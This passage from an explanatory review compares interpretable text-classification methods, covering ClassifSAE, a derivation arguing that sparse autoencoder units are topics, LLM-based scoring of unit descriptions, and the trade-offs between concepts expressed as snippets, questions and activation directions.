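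In tests on seven language models and four data sets, ClassifSAE learned sparser and more coherent concepts than four other methods, and its concepts had the second-largest influence on the predictions. HI-Concept, the previous leading method, needed up to six times as much training time as ClassifSAE. In a model trained on AG News, the concepts included one for technology companies and one for computer security and spam.

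Their measure of coherence is biased toward units that track a subject, though. It averages the similarity between the embeddings of all the sentences that activate a unit. Sentences about the same subject tend to have similar embeddings, so a unit for computer security should score well. A unit for sarcasm would probably score badly even if it detected sarcasm perfectly, since people can be sarcastic about anything.

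The units still need names, so *AnyBottle* (2026) uses a language model to describe them and then tests the descriptions. The language model is given the documents that activate a concept most strongly and describes in one sentence what they have in common. It then receives only this description and 20 new documents, ten that activate the concept strongly and ten that activate it weakly or not at all, and estimates how active the concept is in each. The score is the correlation between its estimates and the true activations. Leaving out documents with moderate activations makes the test easier, but the test is still stricter than asking whether a name sounds right. It would also work for ConRAT's slots, with snippets in place of documents.

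### Is a sparse autoencoder a topic model?

Girrbach and Akata argue that a sparse autoencoder's units are topics. Their continuous topic model adapts LDA's imaginary procedure to embeddings:

1. Draw the document's topic proportions θ, as in LDA.
2. Draw the number of contributions that will make up the embedding.
3. For each contribution, draw a topic according to θ, a direction near that topic's typical direction, and a positive strength.
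4. Multiply each direction by its strength, add up the results, and add some noise.

The argument needs three assumptions. First, the number of contributions grows without limit while each becomes very small, so that their total strength stays finite. Second, all contributions from a topic point in exactly the same direction. Third, the topics' total strengths are independent of one another, given θ.

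The embedding D is then approximately Wa plus noise. The columns of W are the topics' directions, and a lists the amount of each topic. Each amount aₖ is the total strength s times the proportion θₖ. The next step is maximum a posteriori estimation, which finds the s and θ that are most probable given the embedding and the prior distributions. This means minimizing

‖D − Wa‖² / (2σ²) + βs + (1 − κ) log s + Σₖ (1 − αₖ) log θₖ

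where σ² is the variance of the noise, β and κ describe which total strengths are likely, and the α's describe which proportions are likely. If κ and all the α's are 1, both logarithmic terms disappear. The proportions add up to 1, so s is the sum of the amounts, which leaves

‖D − Wa‖² / (2σ²) + β(a₁ + a₂ + … + a_K)

This is the loss of a sparse autoencoder with an L1 penalty. In the example with three directions, the two solutions have totals of 4 and 5.6. With β = 1, the prior makes the first about five times as probable as the second, since e^1.6 is about 5.

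One step in the derivation is shaky. Girrbach and Akata replace the topics' actual shares of the total strength with θ, which is accurate only when κ is large, but they later set κ to 1. For a document with two equally common topics, the first topic's actual share has a standard deviation of 0.05 around one half if κ is 100, and 0.35 if κ is 1. This problem may be avoidable, because setting κ to the number of topics and finding the most probable a, instead of the most probable s and θ, gives the same loss.

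The argument is looser for SAEfarer and ClassifSAE, which use TopK autoencoders. Girrbach and Akata treat the fixed number of active units as an approximation, because finding the most probable set of topics exactly would require searching too many combinations.

They also tested whether the units make good topics in practice. They first estimated a word distribution for each of an autoencoder's 3,072 units, then merged similar units until they had the number of topics they wanted. A language model, Phi-4, tried to find the intruder among six words and rated from 0 to 100 how well each topic's top words fit together. These are averages over five text collections, with three of the eight rival models:

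| Model | Intruders found, 50 topics | Rating, 50 topics | Intruders found, 500 topics | Rating, 500 topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 54% | 77 | 40% | 71 |
| TSCTM | 45% | 70 | 22% | 18 |
| CombinedTM | 41% | 70 | 32% | 51 |
| AVITM | 39% | 69 | 31% | 60 |

Random guessing would find 17% of the intruders. The autoencoder's topics are clearly the most coherent, especially when there are many topics. They also differ from one another more than any other model's except TSCTM's. But the comparison includes neither LDA nor human judges, and it tests the units only after the two extra steps.

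If Girrbach and Akata are right, concepts and topics differ mainly in what the training rewards. An ordinary sparse autoencoder is trained only to reconstruct activations or embeddings, so its units are closer to topics, even though researchers often call them concepts. ClassifSAE is also trained to predict a label, which makes it more like a supervised topic model. Its division of units resembles the one in Ren and colleagues' prediction-focused model, which puts irrelevant words in a separate topic. ConRAT isn't trained to reconstruct anything, so its concepts remain different from topics.

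The units can still capture more than LDA's topics do. Girrbach and Akata note that embeddings also contain information about sentiment, style and length, and the units may pick this up. In a model trained to classify reviews, the activations presumably depend heavily on whether the reviewer was satisfied, so even an ordinary autoencoder would probably find units for praise and complaint.

### Comparing the three kinds of concept

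*Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025), a paper about a software library for explaining language models, suggests a useful standard for whether people understand a model. They do if they can predict which concepts a text will activate, and then predict the output from those concepts. With any of the three kinds of concept, a model can make the second prediction easy by computing its output as a weighted sum of concept activations. The three kinds differ more in how easy the first prediction is.

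| | Snippet | Question in words | Direction in activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a reader can check in the text | Which words the concept's term used | Whether the answer is right | Where the unit is most active |
| What stays hidden | Why the model picked those words | Which words led to the answer | Which other words affected the unit |
| Who names the concept | The reader, after training | A person or a language model, before scoring | The reader or a language model, after training |
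| Accuracy on AG News | 87.5% (EDUCE) | 86.0% (Text Bottleneck Models), 90.0% (CB-LLM) | Same as the classifier it explains |
| Work for each new text | One pass through a small network | One call per concept, or one pass for CB-LLM | One pass through the classifier and the autoencoder |

The accuracies are not directly comparable. Ludan and colleagues trained on about 250 stories, while EDUCE had far more training data. They also tested on only about 250 stories, so their 86.0% accuracy has a standard error of about two percentage points. An autoencoder does not lower accuracy if the original classifier still makes the predictions, but the autoencoder then explains that classifier only as well as it reconstructs the activations.

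The methods also differ in when they need the most computation. Scoring 10,000 reviews on 30 questions takes 300,000 calls to a language model, and every new review takes another 30. An autoencoder needs more computation at the start and little afterwards. Poché and colleagues report that extracting concepts from a small model takes minutes on an ordinary graphics card, while a large sparse autoencoder can take hours.

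Concepts written as questions are much easier to change. If a brewery wants to know how carbonation affects its ratings, it can add a question about carbonation to a Text Bottleneck Model, score the reviews and fit the regression again. With ConRAT or a sparse autoencoder, it could measure that effect only if one of the learned concepts happened to be about carbonation.
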